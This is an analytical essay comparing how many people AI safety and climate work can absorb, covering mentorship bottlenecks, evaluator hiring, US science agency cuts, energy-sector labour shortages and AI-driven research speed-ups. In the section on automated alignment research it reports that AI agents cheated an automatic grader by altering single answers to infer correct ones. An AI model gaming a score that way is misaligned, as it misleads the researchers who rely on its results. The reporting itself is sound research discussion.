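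AI safety is short of research managers as well as brilliant scientists. Research managers help others plan projects, notice when they're stuck and keep them on schedule, and they don't need to be outstanding researchers. The spring review describes them as particularly hard to find. AI companies also need engineers who can build a safety method into a commercial model without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Fellowships can't easily supply these engineers. According to Teichman, people can't learn the work outside the companies, which mostly fill such posts from their own engineering staff.

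AI safety organisations are also short of operations staff, who handle contracts, recruitment and payroll. Openings for generalists can draw hundreds of applicants and still go unfilled. Employers want someone who has run a growing organisation and understands AI safety, but they mostly find keen beginners or experienced managers who know little about the field. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that entry programmes make this worse because almost all of them are for researchers. One head of operations can enable an organisation to take on several more researchers, so research programme places may not be the most useful thing to fund.

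Only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide, according to an estimate that the spring review repeats. If donors give about $1 billion in 2026, each grantmaker will have to assess an average of $17 million to $33 million. As a result, some promising applications aren't properly assessed. But this shortage may be easier to fix than the lack of mentors. Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and Coefficient Giving tripled its technical safety team in the same time. Grantmakers disagree about how much experience the job needs, and at least one at Coefficient Giving started there straight after graduate school.

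### How fast can mentors train more mentors?

A simple model gives a rough speed limit. Suppose each senior researcher can supervise m juniors, a junior takes T years to become senior, and a share p of juniors stay that long. If no seniors leave, then:

growth per year = (1 + pm)^(1/T) − 1

If 100 seniors each train two juniors for five years, and 80% of the 200 juniors stay, there will be 260 seniors, who can each train two more people. The field will have grown to 2.6 times its original size, or by 21% a year. The table shows other cases, all with 80% staying.

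| Juniors per senior | 3 years to become senior | 5 years | 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 12% | 9% |
| 2 | 38% | 21% | 15% |
| 3 | 50% | 28% | 19% |
| 4 | 61% | 33% | 23% |

The middle case matches the observed growth of technical staff, partly by luck, because two juniors and five years are guesses. The match doesn't prove that supervision limits growth, but the observed rate is about what one would expect if it did. MATS has roughly 100 mentors for 120 fellows, or 1.2 fellows each, though many mentors presumably supervise other people in their regular jobs. If 1.2 were the limit everywhere, growth over a five-year training period would be 14%.

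In the model's middle case, a field needs recruits equal to about 23% of its current staff each year, 21 points for growth and 2 to replace juniors who leave. If the workforce in the earlier estimate, including missing people, has grown to 2,200 to 2,900 FTEs by December 2026, that means 500 to 660 recruits a year. Even the fastest case in the table, with four juniors per senior and three years of training, allows only 1,400 to 1,900, fewer than the 2,000 or more who finish a programme. The calculation assumes that policy staff need the same supervision as technical researchers, which nobody has checked.

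Small changes in how many senior people leave or join also affect growth. If a fifth of seniors left over the five years, growth in the middle case would fall from 21% to 19%. If organisations hired one experienced person from another field each year for every ten seniors they already had, it would rise to about 29%. Professors, security engineers and research managers may need a few months to learn the subject instead of five years.

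Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that AI companies are drawing professors and students away from universities. Some of them will do safety research at those companies, but a professor who leaves stops training doctoral students, which reduces the supply of experienced people. Organisations may also want fewer junior staff for each senior person as AI takes over simpler tasks.

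### Hiring in late 2026

Beth Barnes, founder of the non-profit evaluator METR, told Business Insider in August that the organisation could raise the money it needed but couldn't find the people. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports that METR had 35 staff and was offering salaries of up to $503,000. Barnes wanted a team many times larger. Her colleague Neev Parikh said he would be very happy if the whole field had ten times as many people.

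Barnes is one employer, and every employer would like more good applicants, but other evidence from 2026 supports what she says about money. In May, Benjamin Todd and his interviewer concluded in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* that ambitious projects could find plenty of funding. The budget of AVERI, an auditing institute, gives a rough idea of how many posts new donations could fund. It wanted $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), which is about $464,000 per person per year. At this price, 1% of the lowest estimate of coming philanthropic wealth, or $370 million a year, would fund about 800 posts. The money could then arrive faster than the field could train people to use it.

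Lawmakers may add to the demand. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that Illinois passed a law in July that has outside auditors check whether AI companies keep their own promises. A stricter Massachusetts bill, still before the legislature in November, would require yearly audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months. Irwin writes that too few people have the right skills to carry out these audits and evaluations. Two members of Congress are drafting a bill that would have the government do some of the work until there are enough auditors.

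Anthropic and OpenAI are also asking for more outside testing, according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026). In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. If five companies each gave six outside testers such access, they would need 30 people, nearly all of METR's staff as of August.

Hiring quickly for this work can compromise its independence from AI companies, because the people who best understand advanced models often come from the companies that build them. METR's president, Chris Painter, thinks clear regulation would persuade more company staff to join. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and already too close to Anthropic to hold it to account. METR says some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It refuses money from leading AI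 companies and their employees but accepts computing power.

A longer list of evaluators wouldn't necessarily help either. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) looked at the twelve members of an association of evaluators and found that the same people sat on different boards and that many of the members had funding from the effective altruism movement. His tone is hostile, and shared funders don't show that anyone's results are wrong. But a field of a few thousand people will struggle to supply hundreds of auditors who have no ties to the companies or to each other. Accountants and safety engineers from other industries would be more independent but need more training.

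### More researchers, or better directions?

Some people doubt that extra researchers would achieve much even with good supervision. Most technical organisations that Teichman interviewed currently want people who can run experiments quickly within an existing line of research. He suggests that training people to choose new lines may be worth more. Suppose there are ten plausible directions and only one is useful. If 100 newcomers spread out evenly, ten of them work on the useful one. If better judgement let them rule out eight of the others, 50 would, which would otherwise take 400 more people.

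Nobody knows how to train such people reliably. Employers told Teichman that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. Many of the people who now set research directions began as juniors. About 10% of the MATS alumni who graduated before 2025 have co-founded a company or research organisation that is still active, including the evaluator Apollo Research. A programme that admitted only people with proven judgement would miss some of them. When the right direction is unknown, having more people can also help find it, as long as they don't all pick the same popular topics.

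The case for rapid growth depends a lot on how much time there is. At 21% a year, the field would need 12 years to reach the tenfold size Parikh wants. At 61%, the fastest rate in the table, it would take just under five. But in one of the scenarios Todd plans for, AI companies automate their own research within one to four years, and a beginner who starts now might not be senior by then. In his slower scenarios, very powerful AI arrives by the end of the 2030s or later, which leaves time to train several generations of mentors.

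Todd thinks training can be worthwhile even if timelines are short. He estimates that someone who spends a year becoming 20% more productive makes up the lost time in four or five years. If the training needs supervision, it takes longer to make up the time, because the mentor loses time too. An organisation that expects to do its most important work within three years would probably spend its money better on one experienced engineer than on three beginners. An organisation planning for ten years should do more of the training itself, even if this slows its research at first.

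Programmes have started to adjust. MATS moved to three fellowships a year in 2026 and added a track for people who want to found organisations or help the field grow. Its new residency takes up to 30 people a year to do their own long-term research, at salaries of $155,000 to $285,000. Anthropic has opened a residency for established technical leaders, according to cleverhack. These places are few, and getting experienced people to move is hard. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 13 professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience in technology, policy, law and other fields, who described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made.

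## How many more people could climate work employ productively?

AI safety has money for posts it can't fill. In climate work, this problem mainly affects energy companies, which struggle to find electricians and grid engineers. Climate researchers compete for a small number of openings, and the United States has been cutting research posts since early 2025. Climate policy also seems to have too few posts for the people who want them, though there is less evidence for this.

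### Almost ninety applications for each post

There were more than 5,000 applications for 57 posts as early-career chapter scientists on the IPCC's Seventh Assessment, according to ICTP's *Global Climate Excellence*. The posts were for scientists from developing countries and economies in transition. ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, ran the selection with a network of science academies and some of the IPCC's coordinating lead authors. About 1.1% of applications succeeded, compared with 1.6% at Anthropic's fellowship. Wellcome, a British research charity, has committed four years of funding for stipends, equipment and travel.

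Several coordinating lead authors told the organisers that the applications were so good that shortlisting was hard. The acceptance rate doesn't show how many applicants could have done the job, but even if only one in ten was suitable, there were about nine suitable people for each post. One more good applicant would then add only the difference between her work and that of the person she displaces.

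An IPCC post may be unusually attractive, so an ordinary research job in the same countries could draw far fewer applicants. A better test would compare how many people finish a climate doctorate each year with how many permanent posts open. No such worldwide count seems to exist.

### Why a large field can have few openings

The number of openings depends on how many people leave and whether the field is growing. Suppose a field has 1,000 permanent posts and people hold them for 30 years, so about 33 people retire each year. If each permanent researcher has one doctoral student graduate every three years, the field produces about 333 doctorates a year.

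| Yearly change in permanent posts | Openings per year | New doctorates per opening |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by 7.3%, like climate papers from 2014 to 2021 | 106 | 3 |
| No change | 33 | 10 |
| Shrinks by 2% | 13 | 25 |
| Shrinks by 3.3% or more | 0 | no openings |

Many graduates want other careers, so the real competition is milder. But if a field of this size shrinks by 2% a year, its openings fall by more than half, even though it employs almost as many people as the year before. A cut therefore hurts newcomers most, even if no permanent researcher loses a job.

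A field can be short of staff even as it shrinks. When an agency freezes hiring, the remaining staff have to take on the work of those who leave or let it go undone. The agency would benefit from more people but has no posts to offer them.

### The cuts in the United States

This has happened at several US agencies that do or fund climate research. Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On* gives their staff numbers before and during the first year of Donald Trump's second term.

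| Agency | September 2024 | 1 October 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | 12,434 | 10,466 | −1,968 (−15.8%) |
| US Geological Survey | 8,417 | 6,776 | −1,641 (−19.5%) |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 16,839 | 15,166 | −1,673 (−9.9%) |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | 1,717 | 1,402 | −315 (−18.3%) |

The losses continued after October. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) uses personnel data through the end of 2025 and puts the losses at around 20% for NOAA and the Geological Survey and over 30% for the NSF. NASA, which runs many of the satellites that observe the climate, had lost more than 4,300 people, or 24% of its staff, by January 2026.

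Few of these people left through formal layoffs, and the data show no completed layoffs at NOAA or the Geological Survey. About a third of the more than 15,000 people who left science agencies in 2025 accepted an offer to resign and keep their salary for some months, and many at NOAA retired. The administration also fired large numbers of recent recruits, which a court later ruled illegal. New hires made up no more than 2% of the workforce at any agency Zhang examined.

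Experienced researchers were among those who left. An analysis by the journal *Science*, reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project's *10,000 scientists gone* (2026), found that 14 agencies lost roughly three times as many people with science and engineering doctorates in 2025 as in 2024. Departures rose most at NOAA, the EPA and the Forest Service.

All of these figures include jobs outside climate work. NOAA also employs weather forecasters and fisheries managers, and the Geological Survey studies earthquakes. The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that studies the US government, reports a much larger loss of 117,840 employees from "science agencies" between September 2024 and February 2026, but it includes the agencies that run national parks and inspect food.

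NOAA, the Geological Survey, the NSF and NASA together lost about 8,200 staff. If a tenth of them did climate research, which is only a guess, about 800 climate research jobs were lost. That is 3.5% of the middle estimate of 23,000 core climate scientists worldwide, so the ratio of 15 climate scientists to each AI safety researcher would hardly change. But about as many people would retire from the whole field each year if careers lasted 30 years.

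Federal staff numbers also leave out universities, where grants pay many doctoral students and postdocs. The Partnership for Public Service found that project grants in its category for environmental research and innovation fell by 78.9% between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Part of the drop may be due to unusually large one-off grants the EPA made in 2024. The climate scientist Zachary Labe told High North News that many students had lost their graduate school offers at the last minute, and that he feared a complete gap in the next generation of scientists.

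Government Executive (2026) reports that Congress largely rejected the cuts Trump proposed for 2026 and kept NASA's science funding close to existing levels instead of halving it. The administration still reduced spending by cancelling grants, including NSF grants, so the budget Congress approves is a poor guide to how many scientists will have jobs.

The threat of cuts was enough to leave the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado short of staff. The White House announced in December 2025 that it would break up the centre, which has more than 800 employees according to Atmos, and the NSF then moved to hand its supercomputers to another operator. A judge temporarily blocked the transfer in June. By then, eight specialists had left the computing laboratory and 16 people had left other parts of the organisation that runs NCAR (Zhang, 2026, *Judge Temporarily Blocks Transfer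 of NCAR Supercomputer*). The judge found that the organisation was understaffed, couldn't easily replace those who had left and was struggling to attract new staff.

The government's lawyer argued that the departures were premature because the NSF hadn't made a final decision, according to Scientific American's *Top climate research center at risk of cuts sues Trump administration*. But employees who need a steady income may not want to wait for that decision. Few people know how to run a climate supercomputer, and those who do can usually find more secure jobs elsewhere. In November, Sobel (2026) wrote in *Cuts, evictions, and job losses* that the traditions behind American science were under siege and that it was unclear what would come next.

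### Where did the scientists go?

There is no good count of where they went. Some retired, and some found money to continue outside government. For example, former staff of NOAA's Climate.gov website built a replacement, Climate.us, according to DW.

Many US scientists looked for jobs abroad. Michigan Public (2026) reports that they sent nearly a third more applications for foreign jobs than in the same period of 2024. Applications to Canada rose by 41% in the first three months of 2025, according to Asparagus Magazine's *Climate Scientists Navigate the Storm Caused by NOAA Cuts*. In a poll by the journal *Nature* that March, three-quarters of more than 1,600 respondents said they were considering leaving the US. People who want to leave are more likely to answer such a poll, and far fewer have moved.

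Aix-Marseille University in France launched a €15 million programme in March 2025 for US researchers in several fields, including climate change, and soon heard from 120 interested people, according to The Star's *Brain drain?* (2025). *Europe wants to attract American scientists* (Hadden, 2025) reports that the university welcomed eight Americans that June.

The European Union and France made larger pledges, of €500 million and €100 million, and Canada is spending more than $1 billion to attract foreign scientists and bring Canadians home. If a researcher and a small team cost €200,000 a year for five years, the EU's money would pay for 500 such teams. That is consistent with Scientific American's *Dozens of countries are trying to lure U.S. scientists abroad*, which says the EU's pilot programme will fund hundreds of researchers from any country.

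These programmes cover every science, so climate researchers will get only some of the places. By comparison, 10,109 people with doctorates in science, engineering or health left the US government in 2025, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Unraveling of Public Science*. Foreign recruitment can help some scientists continue their careers, but it can't replace the American posts.

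### Too few electricians

About 60% of the more than 400 energy companies in a 2025 survey had trouble hiring, according to the global trade union federation IndustriALL. The workers hardest to find include electricians, power-line workers, solar installers, welders and pipefitters. The IEA adds engineers, particularly in nuclear power. It also reports that more than half of a group of over 700 energy firms, trade unions and educators described critical hiring bottlenecks. The 400 companies are probably part of that larger group, which would mean the two results aren't independent evidence.

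A survey like this shows that employers are unhappy, but not how many workers are missing, because a company that offers low pay will report a shortage even if plenty of electricians live nearby. Workers' ages are firmer evidence. In advanced economies, the energy sector has 2.4 workers approaching retirement for every worker under 25, while the numbers are about equal in emerging and developing economies. Grids are under more pressure than most sectors worldwide, with a ratio of 1.4, compared with 1.2 for the whole economy.

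The IEA estimates that two in three energy hires between now and 2035 will replace retirees. To add the 3.4 to 4.6 million jobs expected under today's policies, employers would have to hire about 10 to 14 million people, or 1 to 1.4 million a year. Slightly more than half of existing energy jobs are climate-related on the broad definition. If the same is true of the new hires, employers would have to hire 500,000 to 700,000 people a year for climate-related energy work.

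Assuming the same number of retirements, the energy sector would need to hire about 22 to 24 million people on the path to net-zero emissions by 2050, which would add nearly 15 million jobs. Some of those hired would have to replace workers in coal and oil, unless those industries shrink faster than their staff retire.

### Would higher pay or faster training help?

Wages at renewable energy companies rose by just 0.8% in 2025, compared with 3.7% in oil and gas. Companies desperate for workers would probably raise pay quickly, so the shortage may be milder than employers say. Alternatively, developers who have already agreed a price for their electricity may be unable to afford higher wages.

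Better pay would help an individual company hire electricians, but it would do less for the whole sector at first, because electricians are scarce in other industries too. If a solar developer outbids a builder for electricians, the solar farm opens sooner but a homeowner waits longer for a heat pump. Over several years, higher wages should also lead more young people to learn the trade.

Training adds to the total number of workers, but it has not kept up with demand. Across the economy, demand for workers with applied technical skills grew by 16% between 2015 and 2022, while the number of people finishing relevant vocational courses grew by 9%. The IEA says the number of graduates entering energy would have to rise by about 40% to keep the gap from widening by 2030. Expanding the courses would cost $2.6 billion a year worldwide, roughly 0.3% of annual investment in renewable energy at the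 early-2025 rate.

Funding classrooms won't be enough if students can't afford to attend. The main barriers respondents named were the cost of training, wages lost while studying, and not knowing that the programmes exist. Paid apprenticeships deal with the first two. Recruiting more women could also help, since they make up less than 5% of workers in technical and vocational fields.

An electrician's apprenticeship often takes about four years, so someone who starts in 2027 won't qualify until 2031. Before then, most of the extra workers will have to come from other jobs. About two-thirds of oil and gas supply workers, some 8 million people, have the basic skills to move into other parts of energy after targeted retraining. Many would have to accept lower pay, because oil, gas and nuclear pay the most. That will matter less to people who have already lost their jobs, and several major oil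 companies announced job cuts in 2025.

Public money seems better spent on training, with pay high enough that people stay once they qualify. Neither training nor pay will close the gap by 2030 unless many experienced workers also change industries.

### Are climate policy offices short of staff?

The clearest evidence of lost policy staff also comes from the United States. The EPA, which sets limits on pollution from power plants and cars, closed its environmental justice offices and tried to dismiss more than 1,000 scientists from its research arm. The largest staff losses at the science agencies Zhang examined were in administration and in programme management and analysis.

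Permitting offices have lost experienced people as well. Libby Jewett, who founded NOAA's ocean acidification programme, took what was technically a demotion in 2023 to help with permits for offshore wind farms, according to Inside Climate News' *How Trump Derailed a NOAA Pioneer’s Move From Climate Impacts to Solutions*. She retired in 2025. We can't measure a shortage from one case, but the hiring freeze would have made it hard for her team to replace her.

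One extra person in a permitting office could prevent a large amount of emissions. Suppose a new reviewer gets two 100-megawatt wind farms approved a year earlier. At an average of 35% of full output, they generate about 610,000 megawatt-hours in that year. If this replaces electricity from coal, it avoids roughly 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Hiring more people to process permits speeds up wind farms only if permits are what is delaying them. If the wind farms are also waiting for a grid connection or electricians, faster approval won't get them built sooner. The government also has to want the wind farms. Trump's EPA administrator is overseeing efforts to roll back climate rules, so a recruit there might spend their time helping to repeal them.

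There is hardly any evidence on vacancies in poorer countries' ministries. A climate team of 20, the low end of the earlier guess for smaller governments, has to report the country's emissions, prepare its climate plans, attend negotiations and apply for international funding. Adding five people would enlarge that team by a quarter. Adding five in each of the roughly 175 smaller governments would employ 875 more people and, at $40,000 each, cost $35 million a year.

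The applications for the chapter scientist posts suggest that many of these governments could find capable candidates if they had the money to hire them. But a good climate scientist may not know how to draft a law or negotiate a loan, and people who do can often earn more at a development bank. Some ministries probably lack both money for salaries and applicants with the right experience.

### Where one more person counts most

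If careers last 30 years and core climate research stays the same size, retirements create about 800 openings a year. If the number of posts grew by 7.3% a year, there would be about 2,400 openings a year. AI safety could take on about 500 to 660 people over the next year. So although climate research is about 15 times as large, it may not have many more openings for newcomers, and this year it could have fewer.

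Climate work could employ far more people if there were money to pay them. Unlike AI safety, climate research has plenty of experienced supervisors. If half of the 23,000 researchers are senior enough to supervise and each took on one more researcher, the field could absorb about 11,500 more people. At $150,000 to $250,000 each, they would cost $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion a year. This estimate doesn't address how much their work would help the climate.

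Where employers can't fill their vacancies, each qualified electrician or grid engineer adds nearly a full person's work. Much the same is true of the people who keep climate supercomputers running, provided their employer survives. Someone with a new climate PhD adds much less by applying for a post that several others could fill. A donor who pays for another post would help more.

Policy work probably has the largest effect per person, but only where an office has a vacancy and the government wants to cut emissions. Someone with a climate doctorate and no research job might do more good in a small country's climate ministry than in another temporary university post, if a donor or the government can pay the salary.

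## Do headcounts still measure effort when AI does part of the research?

A headcount measures research effort only while people do the research. Scientists in both fields now use AI to write code, read papers and analyse data, so ten researchers may do as much as twelve did a few years ago. The increase could be much larger in some kinds of AI research.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, give a useful average for science as a whole. They surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of this time back into research. If 40 hours' work now takes 33, each person does 40/33, or about 1.21, people's work:

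effective headcount = people × hours the work used to take ÷ hours it takes now

The middle estimate of 23,000 core climate scientists becomes about 27,900, and the 1,500 technical AI safety researchers become about 1,800. The ratio is still 15 to 1 because the gain is the same in both fields. AI changes the ratio only if it helps one field more than the other.

The 1.21 gain may be too high. Hall says in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. Of those who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking the AI's output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved don't already exclude this checking, someone who spends a quarter of them on it saves only 5.25 hours, and the gain falls to 1.15.

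More work also doesn't always lead to more discoveries. A lab that can run only ten experiments a year doesn't learn much faster if AI gives it a hundred ideas to test. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

### How much faster is AI research?

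*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete half the time, where length means how long skilled people take. On mostly software tasks, this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models have reached 27 hours. Models do worse when a computer can't check the answer. When METR, which ran the study, asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

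The best evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other companies' models lowers that estimate to 1.4. METR staff guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check the conclusion properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

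Anthropic's statements have varied. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a confidential version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just under twofold, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from internal models. Such reports are weak evidence, because in METR's earlier trials, AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced software developers down while the developers believed they were working faster. METR (2026) thinks newer models probably do speed developers up, but the results of its follow-up trial were also consistent with no effect. METR explains that the trial probably understates any gain, because some of the keenest AI users no longer take part in studies that make them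 do tasks without it.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how a tenfold gain for researchers could be consistent with a doubling of AI progress. AI models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, as in the earlier model with a = 0.5, the required increase in labour is the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Easy improvements also run out sooner, so Cotra's best guess for today is about ten times.

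That guess depends heavily on a. If a were 0.75, the same two- to threefold gain in methods would need only 2.5 to 4.3 times as much labour. The calculation also covers research that makes models more capable, where researchers can often measure success with a benchmark. Safety researchers at the same company can use the same internal models, but more of their work may depend on judgement.

### AI agents that do alignment research

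In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested AI on an alignment problem. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. For example, if the teacher gets 60% of questions right and training on correct answers gives 80%, a strong model that gets 75% scores 0.75.

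Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, which newer Anthropic models have since surpassed, reached 0.97 within five days by proposing their own methods, running experiments and sharing results. The agents ran for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The comparison overstates the agents' ability because the researchers chose a problem that a computer could grade, allowed unlimited submissions, and spent their own seven days tuning known methods instead of inventing new ones. The agents also found ways to cheat that the team had not predicted, such as changing a single answer and seeing whether the score rose to work out which answer was correct.

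Some of the gains carried over to new problems. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding questions, while a second one worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The team suspects it applied the method badly.

People still mattered at the start and end of the research. The agents made faster progress when researchers gave each one a different direction, because otherwise they converged on a few popular ideas. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving to designing evaluations, which is similar to the task that models failed in METR's test.

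In a later trial, Anthropic had Claude train other models to do better on public benchmarks that test for failures such as deception and flattery. The trial applied the approach to more realistic problems, but again relied on benchmarks to grade the results. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

### What AI has replaced in climate research

A traditional climate model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves physics equations for each cell, with approximations for clouds and other processes too small for the grid. NeuralGCM, a model from Google, keeps the equations for large-scale motion but uses a neural network for the small processes. It runs 3,500 times faster than traditional methods, according to *AI Transformative Role in Advancing Science*, a post on AiDOOS's company blog. At that rate, a simulation that used to take a year would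 finish in two and a half hours. Part of the speedup comes from NeuralGCM's coarser grid, since Google compared it with a far more detailed model.

NeuralGCM mostly saves computer time. Scientists usually do something else while a simulation runs, so their own output rises much less than 3,500-fold. If waiting for simulations takes up a fifth of a project, eliminating the wait makes the project only 1.25 times as fast.

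AI weather models haven't fully replaced physics-based ones either. The European weather centre in Reading began running an AI model in February 2025 alongside its physics-based model. AI models also learn from decades of past weather data that physics-based models helped to reconstruct. Forecasters can check a weather forecast within days, but nobody can check a climate projection for 2080 until then.

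Camporeale and Bortnik (2026) argue in *Seven Ways to Use LLMs in the Earth and Space Sciences* that language models can contribute to every stage of research, because language connects the stages. But in February 2026, only about 1.4% of environmental scientists in one dataset used Claude Code, a coding assistant, compared with 2.1% of all scientists, according to *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*. The dataset covers only scientists with linked profiles on the code-sharing site GitHub, and it doesn't measure use of other AI tools.

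The more lasting difference is how much of the work is physical. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions. Scientists hardly used Claude for physical tasks, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). In the study's economic scenarios, output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with today's AI, and rises up to 15- or 16-fold if AI takes over every step that isn't physical. The scenarios are not forecasts, and they come from the company that sells Claude.

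Technical AI safety is close to computer science, since most of its experiments run on computers. Climate research is more mixed. An economist who models carbon taxes may gain as much from AI as an AI safety researcher does, but people still have to drill ice cores and repair ocean buoys.

### From 15 to 1 to perhaps 6 to 1

The table shows how different gains would change the 15-to-1 ratio. It keeps the gain in climate research at 1.21, the survey average, because nobody seems to have measured it for climate scientists separately.

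| Gain per AI safety researcher | Effective ratio | Points on 80,000 Hours' scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1.21, the same as in climate research | 15 to 1 | 2.4 |
| 2, the scenario for computer science | 9 to 1 | 1.9 |
| 4, the low end of Cotra's initial range | 4.5 to 1 | 1.3 |
| 10, Cotra's guess for Anthropic | 1.8 to 1 | 0.5 |

The last row is too extreme for the whole field, because most AI safety researchers don't work at companies with powerful internal models. If 300 of the 1,500 do and become ten times as productive, while the rest become 1.21 times as productive, the field does the work of about 4,450 people and the ratio is 6 to 1. If the 300 become only four times as productive, the ratio is about 10 to 1. A ratio between 6 to 1 and 10 to 1 seems reasonable for late 2026, though it could easily be wrong, since it applies an estimate for capability research to safety staff.

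AI also speeds up the companies whose systems create the risk. If they reach a dangerous level of capability in half the time, safety researchers have to work twice as fast to finish the same amount of work beforehand. If AI makes them only 1.21 times as fast, they would finish about 60% as much. A lower effective ratio therefore doesn't mean AI safety research is catching up with the risk.

### More computers, or more people who can judge?

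One view is that human numbers will matter less and computing budgets more. Running an agent at $22 an hour for 1,700 hours, about a person's working year, costs around $37,000, well below the $150,000 to $250,000 assumed earlier for a researcher. If donors spent 1% of their roughly $1 billion for AI safety on such agents, they would get about 450,000 hours, as many as 270 people work in a year, and no headcount would show the increase. But an agent's hour may be worth much less than a person's, and experiments on large models cost far more than the small ones in that trial.

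Others expect people who choose questions and check results to become scarcer. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, a paper from October 2026, argues that even when reasoning is abundant, scientists still have to decide which ideas to simulate next or test in the laboratory. The microbiologist José Penadés and his colleagues spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. According to Google DeepMind, Google's AI system Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first among five within two days. Penadés recognised it because his team had already done the work. A lab without those results would still have had to test the explanations.

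A strict version of this argument puts a ceiling on the gain. If people must do a share h of the original work, and AI makes the rest f times as fast, then:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/f)

| Share people must still do | AI makes the rest 10 times as fast | AI does the rest instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |

A tenfold gain is therefore impossible while people must still do more than a tenth of the work. The formula assumes that AI can't make checking or choosing any easier, which is probably too strict. Wen and colleagues also doubt that choosing well is essential, because many agents trying varied ideas might do as well as one person with good judgement. That works best when a computer can easily identify which idea succeeded.

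The second view fits the current evidence better, since the most impressive results come from problems whose solutions can be graded automatically. The first view could soon be right for a growing part of AI safety if researchers find reliable ways to grade more problems automatically. It will take longer to apply to climate research that depends on fieldwork or slow observations.

The two views can also lead to opposite conclusions about how neglected AI safety is. If computing budgets matter most, a count should add up what each field spends on AI labour, and AI safety may be less neglected than its headcount suggests, but nobody publishes that total. If judgement matters most, a count should include only people who can choose and check research. Suppose, as a guess, that half of the 23,000 climate scientists can do this but only a quarter of the 1,500 AI safety researchers can, because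 their field is younger. The ratio would then be about 31 to 1, twice the ratio of the full headcounts.

If the first view is right, an employer's computing budget and access to strong models matter more to a newcomer to AI safety than the number of colleagues. If the second is right, newcomers gain more from learning to design evaluations and spot false results than from learning to run routine experiments, which agents increasingly do. But beginners have often learned judgement by running those experiments, so the shortage of senior researchers could get worse unless organisations find another way to teach it.

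A newcomer to climate research has more options that don't depend on either view. Better models still need measurements from oceans, forests and ice, and AI makes the data more useful by letting scientists analyse more of it. Someone who can collect good data, or tell when a fast model has gone wrong, may add more than someone who only runs simulations.
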